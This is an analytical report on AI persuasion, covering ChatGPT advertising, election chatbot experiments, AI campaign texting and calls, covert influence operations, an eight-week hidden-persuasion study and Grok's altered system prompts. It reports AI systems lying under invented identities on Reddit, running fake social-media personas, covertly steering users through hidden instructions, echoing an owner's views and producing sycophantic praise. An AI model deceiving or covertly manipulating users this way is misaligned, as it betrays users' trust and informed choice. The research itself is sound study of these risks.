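Independent researchers have started to check how this works in practice. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), an article for the Brookings Institution, uses a large-scale analysis to examine who sees advertisements on the free and low-cost tiers. Such audits matter because a system that predicts clicks may show an advertisement for a job or a loan mainly to one group even if the advertiser asked for everyone. Finding out whether advertising has affected the answers would need a different test, like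 the laptop comparison.

### The conflict of interest

People use ChatGPT partly to decide how to spend their money, and advertisers pay OpenAI because they want that money. Keeping sponsors out of the answers addresses the most obvious conflict of interest, in which ChatGPT recommends the wrong car because its maker paid. It does less to prevent bias about whether the user should buy a car at all, because neither OpenAI nor its advertisers gain anything if the user keeps the old one.

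OpenAI has a good reason not to let advertisers influence ChatGPT's answers, since people would ask it fewer questions if they suspected that its advice was for sale. In March, OpenAI reported that advertising had not changed its measures of consumer trust. But users could fail to notice a bias, just as most readers in the book experiment failed to notice the steering. Steady trust could therefore mean either that the answers were unbiased or that users had not detected the bias.

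The best argument for advertising is that it pays for access for people who could not otherwise use the product. When Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, mocked the idea in Super Bowl commercials, Altman called the company "dishonest" and accused it of serving mainly "rich people", according to AIChief. He added that more people used ChatGPT for free in Texas than used Claude in the entire United States. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told an industry audience in June that OpenAI wanted advertising to be judged by whether it helped people get things done, not by how much of their attention it took.

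This is a good argument, because a free assistant with a labelled advertisement at the bottom is better for most people than no assistant. At the August rate, however, advertising would cover only about a fourteenth of the loss OpenAI had projected, so it was not yet what kept ChatGPT free. To pay for most of the free access, advertising will have to earn many times more per user, and the pressure to relax the present rules will grow as it does.

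Anthropic, by contrast, has committed to keeping Claude free of advertising, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), which compares companies' official positions as of May 2026. The commitment rules out sponsored links beside conversations, advertiser influence on answers, and product placements that the user did not ask for. This removes the incentive to turn questions into purchases, but a conflict of interest remains, since a company that depends on subscriptions also benefits if customers feel flattered or rely on the product more than they need to. Like OpenAI's promise, the commitment is a policy that the company could revise.

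Google can answer the same question with advertisements in Search and without them in its Gemini app. AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, began carrying advertisements on desktop computers in May 2025, and Google extended them to eleven more countries by December. Its January 2026 statement covered only the Gemini app, and only current plans.

Smaller rivals and social media companies have tried other arrangements. Perplexity, an AI search company, introduced sponsored follow-up questions in late 2024 and later retreated from advertising. In August 2025, Elon Musk told advertisers that xAI planned to sell places in the answers of its chatbot, Grok. That October, Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose what they see on Facebook and Instagram, including advertisements. A chat that contains no advertising can therefore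 still help companies sell things to the user later.

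## AI in election campaigns

OpenAI does not allow advertisements in ChatGPT conversations about politics, so a campaign that wants an AI to argue for its candidate has to find voters and start the conversations itself. Several recent experiments measure how much a campaign could gain from voters who agree to talk to an AI.

### Experiments during real elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek et al., 2025) describes experiments with chatbots during the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections. Each participant talked for three to five rounds with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for one of the two leading candidates. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and they rated the candidates on a 0 to 100 scale before and after the conversation.

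The American experiment took place about two months before the vote and involved more than 2,000 people. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes of conversation. The chatbot for Donald Trump had a smaller effect on likely Harris voters. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved the other side's supporters by about 10 points. Lin and colleagues did not test why the Americans moved less, but by 2024 Americans had been hearing about Trump as a candidate for nine years, so a chatbot must have had little new to tell them.

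The 3.9-point shift is how far Trump voters moved on a scale where 100 is full support for Harris, not the percentage who changed sides. Someone who moves from 15 to 19 will still vote for Trump, and only people near the middle are likely to switch. According to *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, about a third of the effect remained more than a month later, which is a little over one point for the Harris chatbot.

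The chatbots promoting candidates persuaded only people who had started out opposed, as Argyle notes in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*. A campaign would therefore have to talk to hostile voters, who have the least reason to reply. Lin and colleagues also found large effects on support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, which matches Kalla and Broockman's finding on ballot measures.

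Arguments about policy worked better than arguments about the candidates' characters. Most of the chatbots' claims were broadly accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those for their opponents. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, quoted by Nature Asia (2025), attribute this to imbalances in the models' knowledge, which lead to uneven errors even when the models are instructed to be truthful. If they are right, two parties could give the same model the same instructions to be truthful and get agents of different reliability. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that chatbots were about as persuasive when their claims were false, so inaccuracy does not seem to hurt a campaign much.

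### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

A campaign deciding how to spend its money needs to know whether a chatbot persuades people better than the advertisements it already buys. An earlier experiment by Chen, Kalla and others found no significant difference between Claude 3.5 and campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models, testing seven models in two preregistered experiments with 19,145 people recruited online.

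The first experiment, in August 2025, had 12,988 participants. For the topic of immigration, some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video of a real advocate arguing that illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Others discussed the proposal with a chatbot, and a comparison group watched an unrelated video. The chatbots raised the share of people who supported the policy by 20.3 percentage points, while the advocate's video raised it by 13.5. Even Grok 4, the least persuasive of the four models in this experiment, beat the advocate's video by about five points.

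The minimum-wage half of the experiment is weaker evidence because a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page. Chen and colleagues instead used an estimate from their earlier work, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. This gave 5.9 points for the advertisement and 13.6 for the chatbots.

These figures are much larger than the 3.9 points for Harris partly because they count converts, while Lin and colleagues measured how far people moved on a scale. A participant who went from "neither agree nor disagree" to mild agreement counted as a full convert, but might have moved ten points on Lin and colleagues' scale. People also hold opinions about college fees less firmly than opinions about presidential candidates.

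The comparison with advertising favours the chatbots in that their conversations took longer than the video. A typical conversation had seven turns and 614 words from the chatbot, which take two or three minutes to read, while the video took less than a minute and achieved two-thirds of the effect. A campaign can also show a video to someone who would never agree to a conversation.

The second experiment, in November 2025, left out advertisements and compared Grok 4 with three newer models. Each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view, half the time with a plain instruction to persuade and half the time with the information instruction from the *Levers* study.

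| Model | Average effect (points) | Plain instruction | Information instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Claude came first and Grok last on both issues. The gap between those two is probably real, but the gaps between Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini could mostly be due to chance.

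The information instruction made chatbots more persuasive in the *Levers* study, but here it made no difference on average, though it nearly halved GPT-5's effect. It also reduced GPT-4.1's effect in August, from 17.1 points to 12.7, so the result for OpenAI's models is fairly reliable. The gains for Claude and Grok are less certain, since they were under one point in August. A campaign that copied its instructions from published research could therefore have a much less persuasive agent than one that tested a few versions first.

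To find out what the successful chatbots were doing, Chen and colleagues had one model propose ten persuasive strategies and another rate 4,790 conversations for them. Conversations that cited more sources and numbers did not change opinions more. This seems to conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues' evidence that AI persuades by supplying large amounts of information, although rating conversations for named sources differs from counting claims. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the person phone a state representative, were associated with the largest changes in opinion, and GPT-5 made many of them under the plain instruction. But the causation may run the other way, because a chatbot may be more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who already agrees. Similarly, argumentative conversations were associated with the smallest changes, but a chatbot may be more likely to argue with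 someone who disagrees.

The models almost always argued the side they were assigned. They did so in every conversation in the first experiment, and in the second, Claude declined once and discussed both sides instead. A campaign with ordinary commercial access to these models would have had no trouble directing them, apart from any rules the developers enforce on political customers.

### Persuasion by telephone

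All of these chatbots communicated in writing. A team from Brigham Young University and Purdue University, led by the political scientist Ethan Busby, used an AI that phoned people. Dolan (2026) reports in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* that the team recruited about 4,300 American adults in May and June 2025 and first asked them about government spending on defence and on aid to the poor. The team combined the answers to three questions on each subject into a single attitude score.

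The AI then called each person about one of the two subjects. Software converted the person's speech to text, passed it to GPT-4o and read out the reply in one of 14 synthetic voices. The AI asked what the person thought and then gave several arguments for the opposite view. The calls lasted two to three minutes, according to Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026). Participants knew beforehand that they would be dealing with an AI, but the AI didn't mention this during the call.

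On average, people's answers moved towards the position the AI had argued for. They moved more on defence than on aid to the poor, and women's answers moved more than men's. Busby and colleagues designed the experiment mainly to find out why earlier studies had found women less politically persuasive than men. Male and female callers may differ in their choice of words as well as their voices, but the AI could make the same case in either voice. Overall, the voice's gender made no significant difference.

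*The Sound of Persuasion*, an early summary by the research team, reported "important penalties" for female voices that took positions at odds with gender stereotypes. The published paper presents this as an exploratory result that needs further testing. A campaign would therefore gain little by choosing between a male and a female voice for its caller, and would do better to choose the subject carefully.

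The experiment adds evidence about speech, in which an AI cannot present thirty facts in a minute as it can in writing. It is weaker evidence about cold calls, because its participants had signed up for a study and expected to be called.

In December 2023, Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, began phoning voters with an AI caller named Ashley, built by the company Civox. Ashley had a deliberately robotic voice and told voters that it was an AI. Daniels lost the primary, but candidates lose primaries for many reasons, so her loss is very little evidence of how well the caller worked.

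Since 2024, American campaigns have needed people's consent before calling their mobile phones with an AI voice. In August 2026 the conservative group Club for Growth asked the Federal Communications Commission to waive this requirement before the midterms. The group's president argued that political speech deserved the same treatment as calls about parcels and doctor's appointments. Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026) reports that the commission had "zero plans" to act on the request. The petition is some evidence that political organisations expect AI calls to be worth making.

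### Text messages in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns could reach voters more easily by text message. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that a growing number of campaigns used AI agents to text voters before the November 2026 elections. The campaigns gave the agents approved material and instructions on how to engage people. The agents recorded what voters cared about and sometimes tried to change their minds.

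One of these campaigns belonged to Ace Parsi, a Democrat challenging the Republican congressman Riley Moore in heavily Republican West Virginia. Parsi described himself as "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block new data centres that local people did not want. He called using the chatbots probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. He decided to use them anyway because he wanted voters to feel that someone was listening to them.

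An AI agent can hold thousands of conversations in a day. The professional canvassers in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had typically held about 10,000 in their careers, so an agent could match that within days. Even if the agent persuades nobody, the campaign gets something like a continuous opinion survey, with each answer linked to a telephone number. The campaign can then decide whom to visit in person, as Kalla and Broockman's canvassing organisation did, and what to talk about.

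A campaign that uses an AI agent to text voters is likely to gain a modest number of votes. As an invented example, suppose it texts 200,000 people, 5% reply, and half of those stay for a real conversation, which makes 5,000 conversations. If the agent wins a vote in 2% of them, the campaign gains 100 votes, enough to decide a close town council race but very few races for Congress. The real reply rate may be lower than 5%, since people may not want to answer once they learn that a party's AI agent is trying to persuade them.

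Two weeks after the election, Tadepalli argued that there was still no real-world evidence of AI persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, had also written that turning persuasive ability into real-world influence may be hard. Both points are fair, but in election results an effect of 100 votes would be too small to distinguish from the effects of the economy, the candidates and the weather. A campaign could look for it by not contacting a random tenth of its list and surveying both groups just before the vote. Public records would also show which of these people had voted, though not for whom.

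### Voters who ask a chatbot themselves

Far more people could encounter AI by asking ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude their own questions. No campaign directs the chatbot in these conversations, and the clearest problem so far has been inaccurate answers. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides, in which leading chatbots got basic information wrong at rates as high as 48%.

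The largest review is Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026). It covers 63 closely contested races for the House, the Senate and state governorships, and draws on 151,872 answers from seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI search summaries. Some answers were wrong about how to vote and others about who was running. Accuracy differed substantially between services and between English and Spanish questions.

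A wrong registration deadline can keep someone from voting without changing their opinion of any candidate. The gap in error rates between languages suggests that such errors hurt some parties more than others, because Spanish-speaking and English-speaking voters support the parties in different proportions.

Chatbots come closer to persuasion when they recommend parties to voters. Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority tested four chatbots as voting advisers, using invented voters whose views matched particular parties. In more than half of cases, the chatbots put either Geert Wilders's PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first, whatever the voter's views. Nobody appears to have intended this bias, but a deliberate one of the same size would look much the same to voters. The test also shows that a popular assistant could favour some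 parties for a long time before anyone checked.

### Covert campaigns

Some political users of AI hide who they are. Most public knowledge of these influence operations comes from governments and from AI developers, who can see what their customers ask for. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had stopped five operations, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and a commercial firm in Israel. They had used its models to write and translate posts, articles and comments. OpenAI rated none of them above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which measures impact from 1, for posts that stay within one community on one platform, to 6, for operations that provoke a policy change or a call to violence.

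Before the 2024 election, US intelligence agencies similarly judged that AI was an "accelerant" of foreign influence but "not yet a revolutionary influence tool". In July 2024, the Justice Department had exposed a Russian network of 968 accounts on X, whose operators used AI to invent the accounts' supposed owners. An operation of that size once needed an office full of staff, so AI reduced the labour required even if the audience was small.

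A case Anthropic described in 2025 is closer to an AI agent working for a client. A commercial operator used Claude to run more than 100 fake personas on social media for several customers with different political aims. Claude wrote the personas' content and decided when each one should comment on, like or share other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but no post went viral. Anthropic thought the operator wanted lasting, unobtrusive relationships more than attention. If so, view counts are a poor measure of its success.

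These reports measure how many people the posts reached, but nobody surveyed those people to see whether they had changed their minds. The reports also cover only operations that developers caught on their own services. An operator who runs an open-weight model (one that anybody can download) on private computers leaves no record with a developer. Most of the operations used AI to produce posts, whereas the experiments suggest that AI persuades best in conversation. The small audiences are therefore good evidence that posting more text achieves little, but weak evidence about covert agents that talk with people one at a time.

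### Whether rival campaigns would cancel out

If both parties have equally good persuaders, the effects on the result might cancel out. Suppose each party's agent talks with 100,000 of the other party's supporters and converts 2% of them. Each party gains 2,000 votes and loses 2,000, so the result is unchanged. Something similar already happens with television advertising. Rival campaigns spend large sums on it largely because either would be at a disadvantage if it alone stopped.

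But the same tools may not help both parties equally. Lin and colleagues' Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters further than their Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, Claude moved people by 26.2 points when it argued for the more Democratic position and by 11.8 when it argued against it, and the other models showed the same pattern. The two groups were different people with different opinions, so the gap may reflect the audience or the two issues rather than bias in the models. Whatever the reason, if one party's supporters are easier to convert, that party loses votes when both sides use the same agent equally often.

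A party with more money can also gain an advantage. In the example, a party that pays for 300,000 conversations gains 6,000 votes and still loses only 2,000. Bailey and Torres suggest that cheap chatbots may help poorer campaigns, and Parsi's use of them against a sitting congressman fits that view. But the software is cheap for every campaign, and campaigns must still pay for voter lists and for the messages and advertisements that get people to reply. AI probably helps a poor campaign most in a small race, where neither side could previously afford to talk to many voters. If one side already far outspends the other, it can buy most of the conversations.

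The choice of model makes a smaller difference. Based on the averages in Chen and colleagues' second experiment, a campaign that could use only Grok 4 would need almost 60% more conversations to match one using Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer that served one party and refused the other could therefore affect a close race, although the refused party could make up much of the difference with another company's model and better instructions.

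It is harder to say what a campaign gains by lying. False claims persuade about as well as true ones, and a dishonest agent has an unlimited supply of them, but fabricated information made the chatbot in the *Levers* study no more persuasive. In an ordinary policy argument, there are usually enough true facts for either side. A lie is more useful when no true claim would have a similar effect, as with a bribery scandal invented in the last two days of a campaign. The other party may not hear of it in time, because the agent spreads it in private conversations, whereas journalists and opponents can see a false television advertisement.

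Many contests have only one well-funded side. A company facing a ballot measure that would raise its costs may have no organised opponent, and a candidate for county judge may be the only one with a budget. Nothing then offsets their persuasion. Voters also know less about these contests, so they are probably easier to persuade.

Even when the switches cancel out in the totals, individual voters have changed their minds. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's courtroom example, competition helps because the same judge hears both lawyers. Campaign agents talk with people separately, so the 2,000 voters who switch in each direction may each have heard only one side. Neither party has a reason to pay for the other's reply. A voter could ask an ordinary AI assistant for the opposing case, but this would help only if the assistant knew the facts and its owner favoured neither side.

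## Eight weeks of hidden persuasion by a chatbot

An assistant's owner could secretly favour one political side by adding a few sentences to its system prompt. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested the effect of this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They built a chatbot service with web search and voice features like ChatGPT's, and 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used it for everyday questions.

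Participants spent about four weeks getting used to the service and could import a summary of their preferences from the AI they already used. Software then randomly divided them into three groups for eight weeks, ending on 28 September 2026. The first group, of 1,422, had a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against each participant's view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everybody. The second, of 1,106, had an ordinary chatbot. The remaining 632 also had an ordinary chatbot, but in the final survey they talked once with another chatbot that openly argued against their view. The other two groups had a final chat about autumn instead. The researchers paid participants in all three groups $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

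The chatbot had hidden instructions to add one or two sentences for or against basic income when a user mentioned jobs, money, taxes or automation. Someone asking whether AI will replace bookkeepers might read, in passing, that regular payments would give people time to retrain. The chatbot could add such a remark only once per conversation, and had to leave it out if the subject did not fit. A second AI model checked the remarks, and the service cut closing paragraphs that seemed forced.

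Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it relates to many everyday worries. AI companies also have a plausible interest in it. Altman chairs a non-profit that has studied basic income as a response to job losses from AI.

### How far opinions moved

The main results are in standard deviations, and one standard deviation is roughly the distance between a typical person's answer and the average. The voters answered three questions about basic income on a scale from 1 to 5, where one standard deviation was about 1.4 points.

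| Measure | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations (95% range) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Points on the 1 to 5 scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Percentage points on a yes-or-no item (95% range) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

An effect of 0.05 points is equivalent to one person in twenty moving one step along the scale while nobody else moves. The open conversation had an effect equivalent to half the people moving one step. For the yes-or-no item, the researchers used a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month and counted neutral answers as "no".

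The hidden persuasion may have had no effect. The 0.034 is statistically significant on the preregistered test, which was only for movement in the intended direction. But the 95% range just touches zero, the one-point change on the yes-or-no item could easily be chance, and there was no detectable effect in seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks. Even at the top of its range, the hidden effect would be about a fifth the size of the open one.

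The comparison favours the open conversation, because people answered the questions straight after it, while some of the hidden remarks came weeks before the questions. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the hidden effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 21 points lasted. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, a gain of about 13 points shrank to about 5 within five weeks. A proportional decline here would leave about 8 points, still far more than one point.

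### Why the hidden arguments did so little

After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then gave all three groups an economics news story and some suggested questions about money, and by the end the share had risen to 60%. Basic income came up in about 3.4% of the persuasion group's conversations. In those conversations, the sentences naming it typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

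The effect was small partly because the chatbot's remarks were rare, but that isn't the whole explanation. The instructions raised by 51 percentage points the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side. If the remarks affected only people who heard them, the effect on those people was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations, which is only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Velez and colleagues also used participants' earlier chats to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings. The top third heard more than twice as many arguments as the bottom third, but their views shifted no more. The remarks may have been too short, or people may have forgotten them. Participants who had given the chatbot an opening within a day of the final survey showed an effect of 0.10, though they were not a random group.

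Secrecy does not seem to have been what limited the chatbot's influence. In the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It had secret instructions to argue to half of them that social media is good for mental health, and it gave the rest a balanced account. The secret instructions moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the later effect on basic income, although little of this remained nine weeks after the pilot. Hidden persuasion can evidently work when the user is already discussing the subject. Hidden steering also had a large effect in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, where every reader had come to choose a book.

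On five-point scales, people with the biased chatbot rated it 0.13 points higher for "trying to persuade" them and were 0.14 points less willing to keep using it. These differences are small and only just statistically significant, and the group did not trust the chatbot measurably less or send it clearly fewer messages. But suspicion would also reduce the owner's influence. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people had first read a short message saying that it was biased against their side.

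Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a long political argument. A company that wanted a larger effect would need its chatbot to raise politics more often or argue harder, and users would be more likely to notice. The company also cannot rely on users to raise the subject. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation.

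The hidden chatbot's effect was about 10% of the open conversation's. Political scientists have seen similar gaps before. For the *Framework* paper, Chen, Kalla and others asked 12 specialists how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey experiment would remain when the ad ran on YouTube. The median estimate was 14%, with a range from 1% to 60%.

### The absence of AI persuasion outside studies

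Tadepalli reaches a similar conclusion from the 2026 midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with about 90% of it coming from Republicans, who lost badly. If the advertisements had produced a late swing, Republicans should have done better than their polls, but in key races the polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points. One campaign's AI text messages got replies from 1.7% of the voters they were sent to, and only 10% to 20% of those who replied kept talking for an hour or more. At those rates, the campaign in the earlier example, which texts 200,000 people, would gain about ten votes instead of 100.

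Tadepalli calls persuasion in the laboratory "easy-mode persuasion" because volunteers have agreed to pay attention and tend to trust the AI. Simon likewise thinks that being persuasive is the easy part, that getting someone's attention is difficult, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still.

The midterms are weaker evidence than they look, because an advertisement made with AI is not a conversation, and a four-point polling error could hide a half-point gain for Republicans.

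One counterexample is a covert test, described by Linch, in which researchers from Zurich had GPT-4o post under invented identities on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts did better than about 98% of the forum's human users. They also lied freely. One posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. Linch thinks this makes the test a better guide to illegitimate persuasion than a study that follows ethical rules. But the forum's members had asked for counterarguments, so the test avoided the problem of attention that Simon describes.

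Other uses of AI target too few people to affect an election result. AISI lists reports of state-linked groups using AI to invent identities and get hired as IT workers, and of extremists using it to expand recruitment. It adds that such cases do not show how effective the influence is.

I think the behaviour of businesses is better evidence for Tadepalli's side. Linch (2026) observes in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* that industries built on persuasion use AI about as much as other white-collar work does, and far less than software engineering. Sales departments measure their results every week and would have a strong reason to switch to AI if it sold far more than their staff. The lack of visible effects is therefore strong evidence against superpersuasion in everyday use today, but it is very little evidence about whether a popular assistant could move opinion by half a point.

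### Reach times effect

A persuader's effect on a whole population is its reach multiplied by its average effect on the people it reaches. Suppose 2% of adults have an openly persuasive conversation and support for a policy rises by 21 points among them. Support in the whole population rises by 0.02 × 21 = 0.42 points. If half of all adults use an assistant with hidden instructions, and support rises by only one point among them, the total is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 points. (Reach here means everyone who uses the assistant. The one-point figure already allows for the users who never see a remark about the policy.)

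| Method | Reach | Effect on those reached | Effect on the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open conversation, recruited by advertisement | 0.9% | 21 points | 0.2 points |
| Open conversation, assumed reach | 2% | 21 points | 0.42 points |
| Hidden instructions, assumed reach | 50% | 1 point | 0.5 points |
| Hidden instructions, top of the 95% range | 50% | 3.7 points | 1.9 points |

The first row uses a trial from the *Framework* paper. The researchers showed 8,253 people on Meta's platforms an advertisement offering $1 for a conversation with a chatbot, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages. At that rate, a campaign that showed its advertisement to every adult in the country would draw fewer than 2% of them into a conversation. The owner of a popular assistant already has many users, and adding hidden instructions costs the owner almost nothing.

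A shift of half a percentage point is similar to what ordinary campaigning achieves. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* puts the realistic effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point, and notes that shifts of this size can matter a great deal in close races. In a referendum, a half-point shift changes the margin by a full point, because each voter who switches sides takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other.

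These figures are probably too high for a real principal. The experiment's chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, but a company that wanted basic income would gain votes only from people who did not already support it, about 40% of the participants. If the effects on them were average, the 0.42 points would fall to 0.17 and the 0.5 to 0.2, and the comparison between the two methods would stay the same. The one-point effect might also be zero, in which case the result would be zero at any reach.

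### Longer use and more capable systems

The experiment covered one unfamiliar policy. Velez and colleagues would expect even less movement on a subject that divides the parties. But an assistant's owner could slant its answers on every political subject. About 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touch on politics, public policy or social issues. The participants with the biased chatbot held about 65 conversations each in eight weeks, so someone who used Claude as often would have roughly four such conversations in eight weeks and 24 in a year. The user would presumably have raised the subject in many of them, as in the social-media pilot. Velez and colleagues reply that outsiders could detect a bias across many subjects more easily.

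Nobody has measured the effect of years of use. Eight weeks is already long for this field; *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how people respond to chatbots that remember them, followed 992 people for five days. The basic-income experiment gives some reason to doubt that small effects add up, since the weekly surveys showed no growth in the effect and people who heard more arguments did not change their views more. However, even the third of participants who gave the chatbot the most openings to argue heard fewer than two arguments each on average, which is too few to show what effect hundreds would have.

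The participants also had little reason to feel attached to the chatbot. They had used it for a month, partly for the money. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5 in the first four weeks, which is well short of the trust people place in a close friend. The effect of the hidden persuasion was larger among those who trusted the chatbot (0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021), but the difference could be due to chance. A companion chatbot that a lonely person talks to every night, as Barnes imagined, would be a very different test. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which may have made them more wary.

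A more capable system might not have to wait for a chance to bring up basic income. The researchers estimate that each participant held about 18 conversations in which the subject could have come up, and the chatbot mentioned it in only 11% of them. It mostly ran on DeepSeek V3.2 with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and nobody had trained it to be persuasive. A better persuader could turn a question about redundancy pay into a long discussion of basic income that the user believed they had started. If it were then as effective as the chatbot in the social-media pilot, it would have nearly half the effect of an open conversation, or about 10 points. If half the population used such an assistant, the effect would average 5 points across the population, ten times the figure for hidden instructions in the table.

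The difficulty would be doing this without annoying people. Velez and colleagues took 437 messages that the chatbot had answered with a hidden remark, and generated a second reply to each using the openly persuasive instructions. They scored both replies with software that predicts which answers users will like. The replies with a hidden remark scored higher in 67% of the pairs, and in 80% of those where the openly persuasive reply also brought up basic income.

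## When the chatbot's owner is the persuader: the case of Grok

Velez and colleagues had to build their own chatbot service to study an owner's hidden instructions. The best public record of an owner changing a real chatbot's political answers concerns Grok, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok posts many of its answers on X, the social network that Musk also owns, so anyone could compare them, and people noticed the oddest changes within days.

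### What happened with Grok

In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and told it to show its reasoning. This revealed an instruction to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee for making the change without approval. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI reversed the change and that Babuschkin said Musk had not been involved.

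On 14 May, Grok began answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. IT-Online quotes xAI's explanation that an unauthorised change to the system prompt had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". In a statement reported in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI said someone had bypassed its review of prompt changes. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, tighten the review and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. Musk had accused South Africa's leaders of promoting genocide against white people, as SpaceDaily notes, but there is no public evidence that he ordered the change.

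This was inept persuasion. When a user asked about a baseball pitcher's pay, in an exchange Czopek quotes, Grok ignored the question and called the genocide claim "highly debated", then added that South African courts and officials had called it "imagined". By contrast, the chatbot in the basic-income experiment raised its subject only where it fitted the conversation, and its users barely became more suspicious.

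The next changes followed Musk's public complaints that Grok was too progressive. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning". Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that the new answer was low fertility, one of Musk's preoccupations. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI told Grok to assume that opinions in the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. According to Fortune (2025), Grok then told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed the instruction about political incorrectness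 the same day.

xAI's apology, reproduced in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), blamed outdated code that had been live for 16 hours and had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by users. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* adds that the outdated material included instructions not to shy away from politically incorrect statements. Outsiders cannot tell how much each part contributed. On any of these accounts, xAI changed Grok's politics and got something it had not wanted.

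Grok 4, released on 9 July, raised a different problem. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked it for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine. It searched X for Musk's posts on the conflict and answered "Israel". Willison found nothing about Musk in the system prompt and guessed that the model had inferred from Musk's ownership of xAI that his opinion mattered. xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later and added a line telling Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. AFP found that Grok left Musk out of most answers. But the owner's opinions had evidently reached some users without anyone writing an instruction to that effect, so a careful reader of the prompt would not have found the problem.

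In November, Grok described Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Einstein. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning users had set out to provoke such answers, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*.

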